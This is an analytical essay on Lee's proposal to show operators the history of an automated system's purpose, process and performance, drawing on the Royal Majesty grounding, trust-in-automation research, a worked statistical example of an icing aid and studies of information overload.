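# Showing operators the history of an automated system's purpose, process and performance, and the risk of information overload

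## The proposal and the ideas behind it

In research on automation, an operator is a person who supervises an automated system and can accept, correct or override what it does. Examples are a ship's officer watching over an autopilot and a soldier in charge of a robot. Operators often find it hard to judge how far to rely on such a system, because they see little of how it works and because it can run well for years and then fail without obvious signs. In 2012 John D. Lee, an engineer who studies trust in automation, proposed that operators should be able to see what a system is for, how it works and how well it does its task, along with the history of all three, in a display simple enough not to overwhelm them. Including the history makes the display harder to keep simple, because each item gives operators more to read.

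### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At about 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal around 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to the ship's GPS antenna cable, which came loose within an hour of departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating each new position from the ship's compass heading and speed without allowing for drift from wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates because its manufacturer had not programmed it to check the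 data flag that marked them as invalid, and an east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship steadily off its track. The NTSB found that nobody on the bridge noticed the error for more than 34 hours, practically the whole voyage.

The receiver gave the crew some warning when it changed mode. It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second, and from then on its small screen showed SOL, meaning that the satellite position was invalid, and DR, for dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer of the watch could spend most of his time, and nothing changed on the console. The radar map still showed the ship on its planned track because it used the same faulty positions. A separate alarm would have sounded if the receiver's position had differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres, but once the receiver was also on dead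 reckoning, from the same compass and speed inputs, the two agreed almost exactly. Even the positions that the officers plotted by hand every hour came from the receiver. The watch officers testified that they had not seen SOL or DR on that voyage before the grounding, though they understood the symbols and had seen them on earlier voyages.

An automatic logger at the back of the bridge, the bell log, did record the change. It logged engine settings along with the course and speed it received from the GPS unit. Its entries show that the signal dropped out at 12:52, returned at 13:09 and disappeared for good at 13:11. From then until the ship had reached Boston, the log recorded a speed of 12.7 knots and courses that alternated between 197 and 000 degrees. The true course was about 336 degrees. Investigators used these entries to work out when the failure happened. An officer on watch would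 have found only columns of figures with no explanation of the cause, and the same false courses had appeared for about a minute in port that morning, when the receiver may simply have been starting up.

A record made for the operator could instead have been a line on the main console showing that the source of the ship's position changed from satellite to dead reckoning at 13:11 on 9 June. The chirps were over in a second, but the line would still have been there at each of the eight changes of watch that followed.

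One accident cannot show whether it would have saved the ship. The letters DR were in view for the whole voyage, and officers who read coordinates off the same screen did not take them in. They might have missed a line of text just as easily. The NTSB found several causes: overreliance on the automated bridge, poor training, faults in the bridge system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act when a buoy did not appear and lookouts reported unfamiliar lights. The measures it thought might have prevented the grounding were alarms and cross-checks, including a GPS alarm that sounded until someone silenced it, a properly set depth alarm, and an autopilot able to compare the GPS position with that of the ship's second radio-navigation receiver, which gave the right position at the site of the grounding. The case shows how an operator can lack a crucial piece of a system's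 history, but it is weaker evidence that supplying that piece would have been enough.

### Trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, used the Royal Majesty as one of their opening examples. Much of the 2012 proposal's vocabulary comes from their review of research on trust. They define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes", as the ship's autopilot did. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by being wrong. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always follow trust. An operator may trust an autopilot fully but lack the time to engage it.

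Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the example of an unmanned vehicle that tends to be unreliable in a certain terrain but marks threats accurately with a laser pointer. An operator with calibrated trust would watch the vehicle closely in that terrain but rely on it to mark threats.

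Miscalibrated trust leads to two kinds of failure. Misuse is relying on automation when it is wrong, as when the pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control while it flew them into a crash. Disuse is failing to rely on automation when it is right. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Chen and colleagues place misuse and disuse in a matrix with three other outcomes. Accepting a right decision is proper use, correcting a wrong one is proper disuse, and replacing a wrong decision with another wrong one is error. A good display therefore has to make operators more likely both to accept the system's decisions when they are right and to reject them when they are wrong, so a rise in overall use of the system would not by itself be a sign of success.

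Trust can also match a system's average reliability but be misplaced at a particular moment. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do, and functional specificity for how well it distinguishes one component or mode from another. The Royal Majesty's officers seem to have lacked temporal specificity in their trust. The NTSB concluded that they may have thought cross-checks unnecessary because the GPS had proved reliable for three and a half years. Their trust was well founded on that record, but it did not adjust when the receiver's performance changed.

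Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Chen and colleagues point out that workload rises when a menu vanishes as the operator moves off it, because the operator must then remember its values. Situation awareness, a concept they take from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what comes next. On the Royal Majesty this would have meant noticing the letters DR, understanding that the position was now an estimate, and predicting that the wind would carry the ship off its track. The officers didn't notice the letters, so they never reached the other two levels.

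In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had to watch a highly reliable automated system while doing other tasks were poor at detecting its failures, but people whose only task was to watch it caught almost all of them. This is one reason a display meant to help the operator can do harm if reading it becomes another task.

### Purpose, process and performance

Lee and See sort the information an operator needs for well-calibrated trust into three kinds, which later authors call the 3Ps.

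Purpose is why the automation exists, and it concerns whether the operator is using the system for a use its designers intended. Process is how the automation operates, and it concerns whether the algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Performance is what the automation does, and it concerns how reliable, predictable and capable the system is. For example, the purpose of the ship's GPS receiver was to supply positions at sea. Its process was either satellite navigation or dead reckoning, and its performance, when fully operational, was a position accurate to within 100 metres.

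Lee and See arrived at these headings by comparing studies of trust between people, which had repeatedly found that trust rests on something like ability, integrity and good intentions. They grouped the many terms for ability under performance, those for integrity under process, and those for good intentions under purpose. Machines have no intentions of their own, so the parallel is loose, and purpose in Lee and See's account depends on whether the designer's intent has reached the operator.

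Operators can also use one of the three kinds of information to infer another. They can infer something about a system's process by watching it perform, and they can guess how it will perform if they know its purpose. When these inferences clash with what they observe, they trust the system less. Trust based on only one kind of information also tends to be fragile. This matters most with new equipment, which has no performance record yet but may come with a clear statement of its purpose.

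Some experimental evidence supports keeping the three kinds of information separate. In a study by Lee and Neville Moray, participants controlled a pasteurisation system and rated their trust in it on separate scales for purpose, process and performance. They evidently distinguished between the scales. Changes in the system's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, and the presence or absence of a fault affected the process ratings most.

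Lee and See drew a list of recommendations for designers from this framework. The first is to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. A display that reveals a weakness in the system ought to lower trust in it, and Chen and colleagues likewise warn against expecting trust to rise with transparency.

Two of the recommendations deal directly with history. The first is to show the automation's past performance, and the second is to show how that performance depends on the situation. The second is needed because an overall record can hide differences between situations. Suppose a vehicle identifies threats correctly 90 per cent of the time on open ground and 60 per cent of the time in woodland, and does half its work in each. Its overall record is 75 per cent. An operator whose trust matches that figure will trust the vehicle too little on open ground and too much in woodland. Lee and See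 mention air traffic controllers who were taught how the reliability of their decision aids varied with the situation and came to trust the aids more appropriately.

For process, Lee and See advise designers to reveal intermediate results in a form that operators can understand. A route planner might show which routes it discarded and the constraint that ruled out each one. They also recommend simplifying the algorithms, and they raise the possibility that a simpler, less capable system sometimes serves better than a more capable one that nobody can understand. For purpose, they recommend showing the system's intended range of applications in terms of the user's goals. Their other recommendations cover training, caution about giving a system human traits such as a conversational voice, and leaving final authority for some time-critical decisions to the automation.

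They called this guidance tentative. It follows from their model of how trust forms and from studies of separate parts of that model, not from trials of displays that followed the whole list. They also noted in passing that the amount of supporting information must fit the time available for a decision. Lee attached a similar condition to his proposal eight years later.

### Lee's proposal and its two versions

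Lee made the proposal in a talk, "Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trustability", at a workshop on trust between humans and machines in Ocala, Florida, in early 2012. The fullest statement of it here is a paraphrase by Chen and colleagues, who cite the talk but may not use Lee's wording. According to them, Lee proposed making a system more transparent to its operator by showing its purpose, process and performance, "as well as the history of the 3Ps". This information should be presented in a simplified form so that it does not overwhelm the operator, for example in integrated graphical displays, which combine several values in one graphic. Chen and colleagues give no example of what such a history would look like.

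*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an article from the same research group, attributes a narrower proposal to the same talk. In this version, the operator should see the system's 3Ps "and performance history", with no mention of the history of its purpose or process.

This may only be an abbreviation, but it changes what the proposal adds to the earlier work. Lee and See had already defined performance as the "current and historical operation" of the automation and told designers to show past performance. Under the 2018 wording, the historical part of the proposal therefore repeats their 2004 advice. The 2014 wording adds something new, because operators would also see the system's past purpose and process.

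The Army group's design guidance leans towards the narrower reading. Chen and colleagues built on Lee's ideas in their SAT model, a scheme for sorting what a system should show its operator. Their lists of suitable information mention a history of performance twice, but not a history of purpose or process.

Neither account describes what each kind of history would contain, so the right-hand column of the table below is an interpretation based on the definitions above.

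| Kind of information | What the operator sees of the present | What a history could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The current goal, such as detecting threats along a route | Each change of goal, with its time and its cause |
| Process | The method in use and the step under way | The sequence of steps, and each change of method |
| Performance | Current results | Successes and failures, sorted by situation |

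The purpose row in the table uses "purpose" in a different sense from Lee and See. They mean the designers' intent, which seldom changes once a system is in service and so has little history to show. Chen and colleagues mean the system's current purpose, such as the threat detection in the table, which can change several times in an afternoon. A history of purpose is mainly useful in this second sense.

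A change of mode can be a change of purpose or of process. The Royal Majesty's autopilot could follow a programmed track or hold a selected course, and switching between the two changed its purpose. When the GPS receiver switched from satellites to dead reckoning, that changed only its process.

That second change shows why the difference between the two versions matters. A performance history of the receiver would have shown three and a half years of good service. It would probably have gone on looking good after the cable failed, because the bridge system did not check the receiver against an independent source that could have revealed the growing error. The record would therefore have strengthened the trust that misled the officers. Only a history of process would have recorded the event that mattered. By contrast, the operator of the unmanned vehicle that does badly in certain terrain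 mainly needs results sorted by terrain, and a list of every step the vehicle took would add little.

The broader version also requires the display to show more information. Designers can reduce a record of performance to a single figure or a short table, though this hides differences between situations. A record of process grows with every step the system takes. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on a display and called for studies of the effect.

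Their report includes one design that amounts to a small history of process, although they do not describe it that way. It is for an operator who loses contact with an unmanned vehicle. A large red X on the map marks where contact failed, perhaps with a small label giving the time. One dashed line shows where the vehicle was heading, another shows where its programming sends it once contact is lost, and a solid circle marks where it will go when contact returns. The operator sees one event and its consequences on a map already in use, and has no log to read.

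## Why an operator would need a system's history, and what a record can prove

The argument for a history display, meaning any display of a system's past goals, steps or results, has four steps:

1. Operators should rely on a system only as far as its capability warrants.
2. They cannot observe that capability directly.
3. Their own experience with the system is a small and biased sample of what it does.
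4. A fuller record corrects the errors that this sample produces.

In this form, the argument supports a history of performance, but the case for a history of purpose or process depends largely on what a performance record leaves out.

### What operators can see of a system's capability

How far an operator should rely on a system depends on the alternatives as well as the system's capability. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, modelled a task in which people searched an overhead image for a target and could choose between two sources of hints. An automated assistant gave its hint immediately but was right only 70 per cent of the time, while a human commander was always right but took five seconds. Someone in a hurry may have good reason to choose the less reliable assistant. But if an aid is too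 unreliable, people may do worse with it than without it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research that puts this threshold at 70 to 75 per cent reliability.

Operators can also misjudge their own performance. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. A record of the automation's results would not correct that mistake unless it also showed the operator's own results.

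The kind of error matters as well as the number. In the research that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. This is reasonable, since an operator can allow for a gauge that always reads five degrees too high. A bare count of errors would make the constant fault look worse than it is.

Lee and See say that it is often impractical or impossible to watch automation directly, but this depends on what the automation does. If a system marks possible targets on a screen, operators can judge its capability by comparing its marks with the scene, whether or not they rely on them. They can judge a pump controller only while it is running the pump, so an operator who distrusts it and switches to manual control sees nothing that might change their mind. Lee and See suggest this is one reason why trust does not fully recover when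 a system becomes more reliable. Trust can also keep growing despite occasional faults, because operators check a system less often when they trust it highly.

In both cases, what operators see depends on what they already believe. An automatic record would help the trusting operator because it would include faults nobody was watching for. It would be less help to the operator who has switched the controller off, because there would be no new results to record unless someone else was using the same controller or the controller was making trial decisions in the background.

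According to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, people who have neither watched a system work nor seen data on what it can do commonly assume that it is perfect.

### How experience misleads

Lebiere and colleagues offer an account of how operators turn experience into an estimate of reliability. In their model, a person stores each encounter with the automation as a set of three things: the cues in the situation, the choice made and the outcome. How easily a memory comes to mind depends on its activation, A:

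A = log(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ) + noise

Each t is the time since one of the n times the person had that experience, and d sets how fast memories fade. Frequent experiences add more terms to the sum, and recent ones add larger terms. If d is 0.5, for example, an experience from yesterday adds ten times as much as one from 100 days ago. The model then gives extra weight to memories that resemble the present situation and blends their outcomes into an expectation. In the search task, the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to people's ratings. Ordinary memory is therefore enough to explain those ratings, though a good fit in one task does not prove that operators elsewhere judge reliability this way.

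Failures seem to affect trust more than successes do. Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour tends to shape people's trust in it, citing *Trust in automation. Part II*, an experimental study by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which operators ran a simulated process plant. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced the operators' trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of research on trust between people and autonomous systems, considers the study's findings on perceived competence and predictability questionable because it had only six participants.

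Lee and See also report that when a system starts out unreliable and then improves, people continue to trust it less and rely on it less. Trust holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines. Israelsen describes a similar effect in a study of unmanned ground vehicles, where operators were more likely to use a vehicle of medium ability if they had first encountered a highly capable one rather than a poor one. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* builds on an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust fell when an aid got worse but did not rise when an aid started out poor and got better. The paper also raises the possibility that people adjust how much they depend on an aid to match its reliability, even when their stated trust does not change accordingly. If so, biased trust ratings would do less harm than the ratings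 suggest.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a simulator experiment in which 40 people were free to watch videos while their car drove itself on a motorway. On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust dropped at once and then fully recovered, whether the failures came early or late. But even the drivers with early failures had already completed a familiarisation drive and two drives of about 15 minutes each, so they had formed a first impression before the car failed. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how trust recovers from a brief fault than of how a bad start affects trust.

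Some of these biases raise trust and others lower it. New users may expect perfection, while *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, perhaps because each error clashes with that expectation. A display designed only to reassure operators, or only to warn them, would therefore make some operators' trust less accurate. The same figures in a record could correct both too much trust and too little.

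### Muir's suggestion

Muir proposed something close to this in work published from 1987 onwards. As Israelsen summarises it, she started from models of trust between people and asked what users would need to perceive how trustworthy a decision aid was. Her answers included data on the aid's competence at a particular task and a summary of its reliability over time. She also thought users needed sound criteria for judging an aid, which meant understanding its domain of competence, its history of competence and what counted as acceptable performance.

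A pilot who reads that an aid is right 96 per cent of the time also needs to know which tasks the figure covers and whether four errors in a hundred are tolerable. Israelsen's main criticism is that Muir neither explained how to build displays of a system's history nor tested them. Israelsen still sees a need for something like them, arguing that people naturally try to form statistical models of the world but that these models are not especially accurate. He thinks designers should allow for how hard it is to estimate reliability from cases seen one at a time, though he adds that this idea, too, still needs experiments.

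There is some evidence that second-hand information can change how people respond to a system. Lee and See describe research in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. This suggests that a record could outweigh an operator's own experience, even if the record is misleading.

Other findings make it less likely that a summary would influence operators. Lee and See note that specific instances and striking images provoke stronger emotional reactions than abstract data do, so a pilot who remembers one frightening failure may give little weight to a percentage. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their performance with an automated aid, but their trust still did not follow later changes in the aid's reliability. This is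 weak evidence against Muir's suggestion, because participants would have had to add up the results themselves.

### History as an explanation and as a forecast

The three levels of the SAT model (Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency), from Chen and colleagues, show more clearly what an operator might use a record for. Level 1 is the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the system took into account. Level 3 is what the system predicts will happen, with the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty of the prediction.

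Chen and colleagues take most of their examples from the control of unmanned vehicles. At level 1, a dashed line on a map marks a proposed route and becomes solid once the operator confirms it. At level 2, the size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon it could reach a target, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. The operator can see at a glance why the planner did not choose the nearest vehicle. At level 3, the display might show the probability of success with a confidence interval.

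The three levels resemble Endsley's levels of situation awareness, but they do not have to build on one another in the same way. Chen and colleagues say that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, not the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues put "history of past performance" at levels 2 and 3, but not at level 1, which includes only current performance. They do not explain why it appears twice, but a record can plausibly belong at both levels. Suppose a planner sends vehicle B through a muddy valley because vehicle A has got stuck in mud on two of its three attempts. Those attempts are part of the planner's reasoning, so they belong at level 2. They are also evidence of what would happen if the operator sent vehicle A instead, so they also belong at level 3.

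A record that explains a planner's choice has to be the one the planner actually used, however few attempts it covers. Forecasting requires a record with enough cases that resemble the current one. If the planner acted on three attempts by vehicle A, those attempts fully explain its choice but are weak evidence of how the vehicle would do on a fourth. If a display gives the figure without labelling which use it is for, the operator may mistake a true explanation for a sound prediction.

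Under the SAT model, history is supporting material that helps the operator understand a decision or judge a prediction. An operator who is pressed for time may need only the prediction. The argument for history displays depends mainly on their use in judging predictions, since the operator wants to know how far to rely on the system this time.

### The record of an icing aid

An invented example shows how far a record can support such a forecast. Suppose a cockpit aid advises an airline's pilots whether their aircraft can hold its planned altitude. The airline knows whether the advice was right in 1,000 cases, 900 in clear weather and 100 in icing conditions. It then updates the software and collects another 50 cases. The last column of the table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate, calculated from each record by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

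| Record | Advice right | Success rate | Range at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, old version | 891 of 900 | 99.0% | 98.1–99.5% |
| Icing, old version | 70 of 100 | 70.0% | 60–78% |
| All weather, old version | 961 of 1,000 | 96.1% | 94.7–97.1% |
| All weather, new version | 40 of 50 | 80.0% | 67–89% |
| Both versions pooled | 1,001 of 1,050 | 95.3% | 93.9–96.5% |

A pilot flying into ice who reads the overall figure of 96.1 per cent will expect about four errors in every hundred cases. In ice, the old version made 30. That 70 per cent accuracy is near the threshold below which people may do better with no aid. The narrow range beside the overall figure misleads the pilot further, because it suggests precision about performance in ice when it describes only an average over mostly clear weather.

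Personal experience would give the pilot even less warning. If nine of a pilot's first ten cases with the old version are in clear weather and one is in ice, the chance of seeing no error at all is 64 per cent. Even an aid that is wrong 26 per cent of the time will produce ten successes in a row about once in 20 attempts, so at the 95 per cent level ten successes rule out only error rates above 26 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 299 successes without a failure. These calculations assume that the cases are independent and that conditions stay the same, so ten successes from one calm week prove less.

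The update causes a different problem. The new version has been right in only 80 per cent of its 50 cases, but pooling these with the 1,000 older cases lowers the overall figure by less than one percentage point, to 95.3 per cent. An operator's bias towards recent experience is useful here, because someone who has just seen ten failures in 50 cases will probably doubt the aid sooner than someone who reads the pooled figure on a display. A designer could get the same benefit by restarting the count after each update or showing only the latest cases, but the record would then be much smaller.

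Even the new version's figure is hard to interpret without knowing the weather. If the 50 cases had the same mix as before, 45 clear and five icy, the old version would have made about two errors where the new one made ten, so the aid has become much worse. If all 50 were in ice, the new version did better than the old one's 70 per cent, although a difference of that size could well be due to chance.

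Sorting the record by both weather and version makes it more relevant to the pilot's situation but leaves fewer cases in each group. With the usual mix of weather, the new version would have only five icing cases. Even if it had got all five right, the result would still be compatible with an error rate of 45 per cent. Pooling the cases can give a more precise error rate, but it may not be the one the pilot needs. The display should at least show how precise each estimate is. Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges or confidence limits because people find numerical probabilities confusing. "Right in 5 of 5 icing cases" would also be less misleading than "100 per cent".

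### What the record leaves out

Larger samples do not help when the outcomes are unknown. When the aid advises that the aircraft cannot hold its altitude, a prudent crew descends, and no one finds out whether staying would have been safe. Suppose this happened in 50 more icing cases with the old version. Its advice in ice could then have been right in anywhere from 70 to 120 of 150 cases, or 47 to 80 per cent. Better statistics would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from missing outcomes rather than chance.

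The missing cases also probably differ from the others. Crews who trust the aid learn most about its mistakes when it tells them to stay where they are, so a record built from known outcomes would contain few of its false warnings. As with the pump controller, people's decisions determine what evidence exists. A display could show the number of unresolved cases beside the successes and failures, so that operators do not assume those cases were successes.

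An adversary could also make a record misleading. Lebiere and colleagues consider one who degrades a tool's performance without changing what the display shows about it. A long record of good results would be slow to reveal such an attack, for the same reason that the pooled figure hardly moved after the software update. The record might even reassure an operator who had begun to notice that something was wrong.

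The most basic limit of a record is that past results support a prediction only as far as the next case resembles the earlier ones. An operator cannot judge that resemblance from a success rate. If the aid's 100 icing cases all involved light ice, they do not show how it will perform in severe ice. Israelsen makes a similar point about the third level of the SAT model, saying there may be no method for quantifying how a system will perform in an environment where no one has deployed it.

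A defender of Lee's proposal can reply that performance is only one of three kinds of information, along with purpose and process. If the designers state that the aid is for light ice only, a pilot who meets severe ice has a reason for caution even without a record of failures. If the display shows that the aid estimates ice from air temperature and has no sensor on the wing, the pilot can expect errors when temperature is a poor guide. Lee and See's point that people can infer performance from purpose and process is most useful when there are no results to consult.

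A history of process also makes the performance record easier to interpret. With one line giving the date of the software update, the pilot would know that the first 1,000 cases came from a different version. Without it, the pilot wouldn't know that the success rate is an average over two versions. This is the best argument for the broader version of Lee's proposal, because operators would need to read only the changes that affect which past results are still relevant, not every step the system has taken.

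Israelsen describes one attempt to combine these kinds of evidence, a "self-confidence" score for an unmanned ground vehicle that has to escape a pursuer on a network of roads. The score runs from −1, a complete lack of confidence, to 1, complete confidence, and 0 means total uncertainty. It draws on five components:

- how valid the vehicle's model is in the current situation
- how good or bad the outcome is likely to be
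- how well the planning software can solve the problem
- how well the vehicle has interpreted its orders
- how it has performed on past missions

Past performance is meant to make up for anything the theory behind the other components has overlooked, while the other components can account for situations that past missions did not include. But a single combined score does not show which component is low, and an operator would respond differently to a misunderstood order than to a poor record. When Israelsen wrote in 2017, only the component for the likely outcome existed, and nobody had tested the score with human operators.

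Information about purpose and process has its own weaknesses. A method can look well suited to icing conditions and still fail in them, which only results would reveal. This information also takes more effort to interpret than a success rate, which can be read in a second. A pilot who learns that the aid relies on air temperature must still work out what that means for the cloud ahead while flying the aircraft.

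## How overload arises and what a simplified display removes

Information overload occurs when added information makes a person's decisions worse or slower because they cannot process it in the time available. Reading a history takes up some of the time an operator has to make a decision, so whether a display overloads the operator depends on the time available and the operator's other tasks, as well as on how much the display contains.

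This definition suggests that overload is the cause if a pilot decides badly with a long record but well when given another minute to read it. If the extra minute makes no difference, the record may be misleading, as the icing aid's pooled success rate was, and shortening it would not help.

### How added information does harm

Every item on a display takes time to find and read. The Patriot air-defence missile system is an extreme case of how little time operators can have. In its automatic mode, they have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire, according to *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, they could read 60 words in that time. But they also need those seconds to work out whether the target is real and whether it is friendly, and Cummings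 and colleagues consider the time too short even for that.

Adding an item to a display also makes the existing ones harder to find. One of the design principles listed in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) is to keep down the "information access cost", the effort of moving attention from one part of a display to another. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warned in the 2003 edition of its design standard that showing too much information at once makes visual search difficult and can interfere with decisions and control.

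Reading a display also takes attention from other tasks. According to the FAA's 2003 standard, a person who watches only one critical function can respond to a malfunction within a second, while a person busy with something else takes several seconds, which can be long enough for the system to fail. Operators have most reason to consult a history display when the system has just done something odd, which is often when they are busiest.

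The burden grows if operators have to combine several values to get an answer. To find the icing aid's success rate in ice from a list of cases, a pilot would have to count the icing cases and the successes among them, and remember both totals. One remedy on Cha and colleagues' list is to put values that belong to the same task close together or link them by colour, lines or a pattern.

The most serious harm is that the operator may miss the one item that matters. The FAA standard cites research in which people got worse at detecting a signal as neutral background events became more frequent. A log in which nearly every entry is routine creates the same conditions.

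Cummings and colleagues' example of overload is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which part of the reactor core melted. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Hundreds of alarms and warnings went off in a very short time. The operators coped by concentrating on a few explanations, all wrong, and ignoring some of the information that did not fit them.

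But the operators also lacked information. Nothing in the control room showed that the valve was open, and no instrument measured the water level in the core. Silencing alarms would not have supplied either fact. The FAA standard recommends that a warning system let users identify the first event in a series of alarms, because the component that first crossed its limit may point to the cause. This would add an item to the display, but that single line of process history could make hundreds of other items easier to interpret.

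### The inverted U

In a common account of overload, performance follows an inverted U. It is poor when demands are very low, best when they are moderate, and poor again when they are high. Cummings and colleagues adapt the curve from the Yerkes–Dodson law, which goes back to 1908 experiments on mice learning under electric shocks of different strengths. They replace arousal with workload on the horizontal axis. The curve would explain why the same extra display might help an underoccupied operator and harm a busy one.

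A designer cannot work out from the overload account how much to show, because its axis runs from low through moderate to high with no units. Cummings and colleagues say that the point of saturation is hard to predict and depends on the task, the level of automation, the pace of operations, training, experience and other factors. Without an independent way to locate that point, the account also risks becoming circular, because anyone can attribute a bad decision to overload after the fact.

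Their main evidence is a simulation by Cummings and Guerlain in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. New targets appeared every four minutes or every two, depending on the condition. At both rates, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Cummings and colleagues present this as the curve in practice, but they report only a fall at the high end, not the rise that should come before it. Each extra missile also brought extra decisions, so the simulation cannot show what happens when operators see more information about the same number of missiles.

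The FAA's 2003 standard gives a more practical sign of overload, an increase in the information a person must ignore to decide in time. Designers would have to set the critical amount for each system and distinguish operators who skip an item for lack of time from those who skip it because it is irrelevant.

Chen and colleagues expect fuller displays to raise workload because the operator has more to read and process. They expect a computer to offset some of this increase by doing some of the calculations, such as estimating a plan's chance of success. They also cite Lee's suggestion that integrated displays may reduce workload further.

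The two effects work in opposite directions. If a designer adds the line "right in 70 of 100 icing cases" above a list of those cases, the display contains more but the pilot has less to do, so the number of items is a poor measure of the burden. The prediction is also hard to refute, because it does not include the expected size of either effect. A rise in workload would fit the first effect, and no rise would suggest that the second had cancelled it out.

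Extra information can also fail to help without doing measurable harm. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Bass and colleagues on automated air traffic control, in which colours and symbols that showed uncertainty worked better than the system's probability estimate, whether or not it came with the logic behind it. Adding projected flight paths to the display did not significantly improve accuracy.

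### What the works cited for simplification show

When Chen and colleagues report Lee's advice to simplify, they cite three works: Cook and Smallman (2008), Neyedli and colleagues (2011) and Edward Tufte's book *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (2001). Of these, only Neyedli and colleagues tested how people rely on an automated aid.

In Cook and Smallman's study of intelligence analysis, naval trainee analysts and reservists selected evidence that bore on a hypothesis, either from text or from a graphical layout that showed the full range of evidence together. They favoured confirming evidence in both conditions, but less so with the graphical layout. This supports showing evidence in one picture, but not showing less of it. The benefit was a more balanced selection of evidence rather than a lighter workload.

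Later work suggests that such benefits depend on the exact layout. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 people the same kind of task in different formats. People who saw hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns were significantly less likely to show confirmation bias. Swapping the rows and columns removed the benefit, as did presenting the evidence as a paragraph.

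Tufte's book is about designing graphs, not supervising machines. Cha and colleagues summarise his advice as maximising the data–ink ratio by embedding as much information as possible. The ratio is the ink that represents data divided by all the ink in the graphic. A designer can raise it by erasing decoration and heavy grid lines, or by adding data. Neither method removes facts, so a dense display can still be simple by Tufte's standard.

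Cook and Smallman, and Tufte, therefore support Lee's advice on integrated graphics, but they provide little evidence that a shorter history protects operators from overload.

### Ways to simplify and what they discard

An integrated graphic can work better than numbers. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people decided whether an icon stood for something hostile or friendly. Those who saw only degraded icons, which looked less distinct when the identification was less certain, did better than those who also saw probabilities.

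An integrated graphic discards exact values and can hide which source each value came from. Cummings and colleagues report preliminary results from military personnel who matched missiles to missions using a detailed display and a graphical one. They generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much workload, but felt that the graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem fully. The graphical version also used a search algorithm to narrow the options, so the graphics may not have been the only reason for the complaint. The FAA's 2003 standard recommends switching between integrated and separated arrangements. An integrated one helps people judge a system's overall state, and a separated one draws attention to the part that has gone wrong.

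Ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed, shows a system's limits as shapes. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed fuel display in which a grid of squares stands for a vehicle's full tank. Coloured blocks show how much fuel each plan would use, and a red line marks the level at which the vehicle must refuel. Operators can see whether a plan crosses the line without having to subtract. Some evidence suggests that the approach works. Cha and colleagues cite a study by Jamieson in which operators of a petrochemical process scored higher and diagnosed faults better with an ecological display than with the existing one.

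Such a display omits whatever its designers did not treat as a limit. It also tends to omit history, because the shape shows the present margin but not how the system reached it. The fuel grid would show that a plan leaves enough fuel in the tank, but not that the last three plans used more than the planner had predicted.

Another method is to show a summary first and the detail on request. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) recommends this for explanations and adds that users should be able to reach the data behind any processed result. All the detail remains available, but the operator has to suspect a problem before looking for it. The officers of the Royal Majesty trusted their GPS receiver and would have had little reason to open a detailed record of it. The summary therefore has to include any event that should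 prompt suspicion, such as the receiver's switch to dead reckoning.

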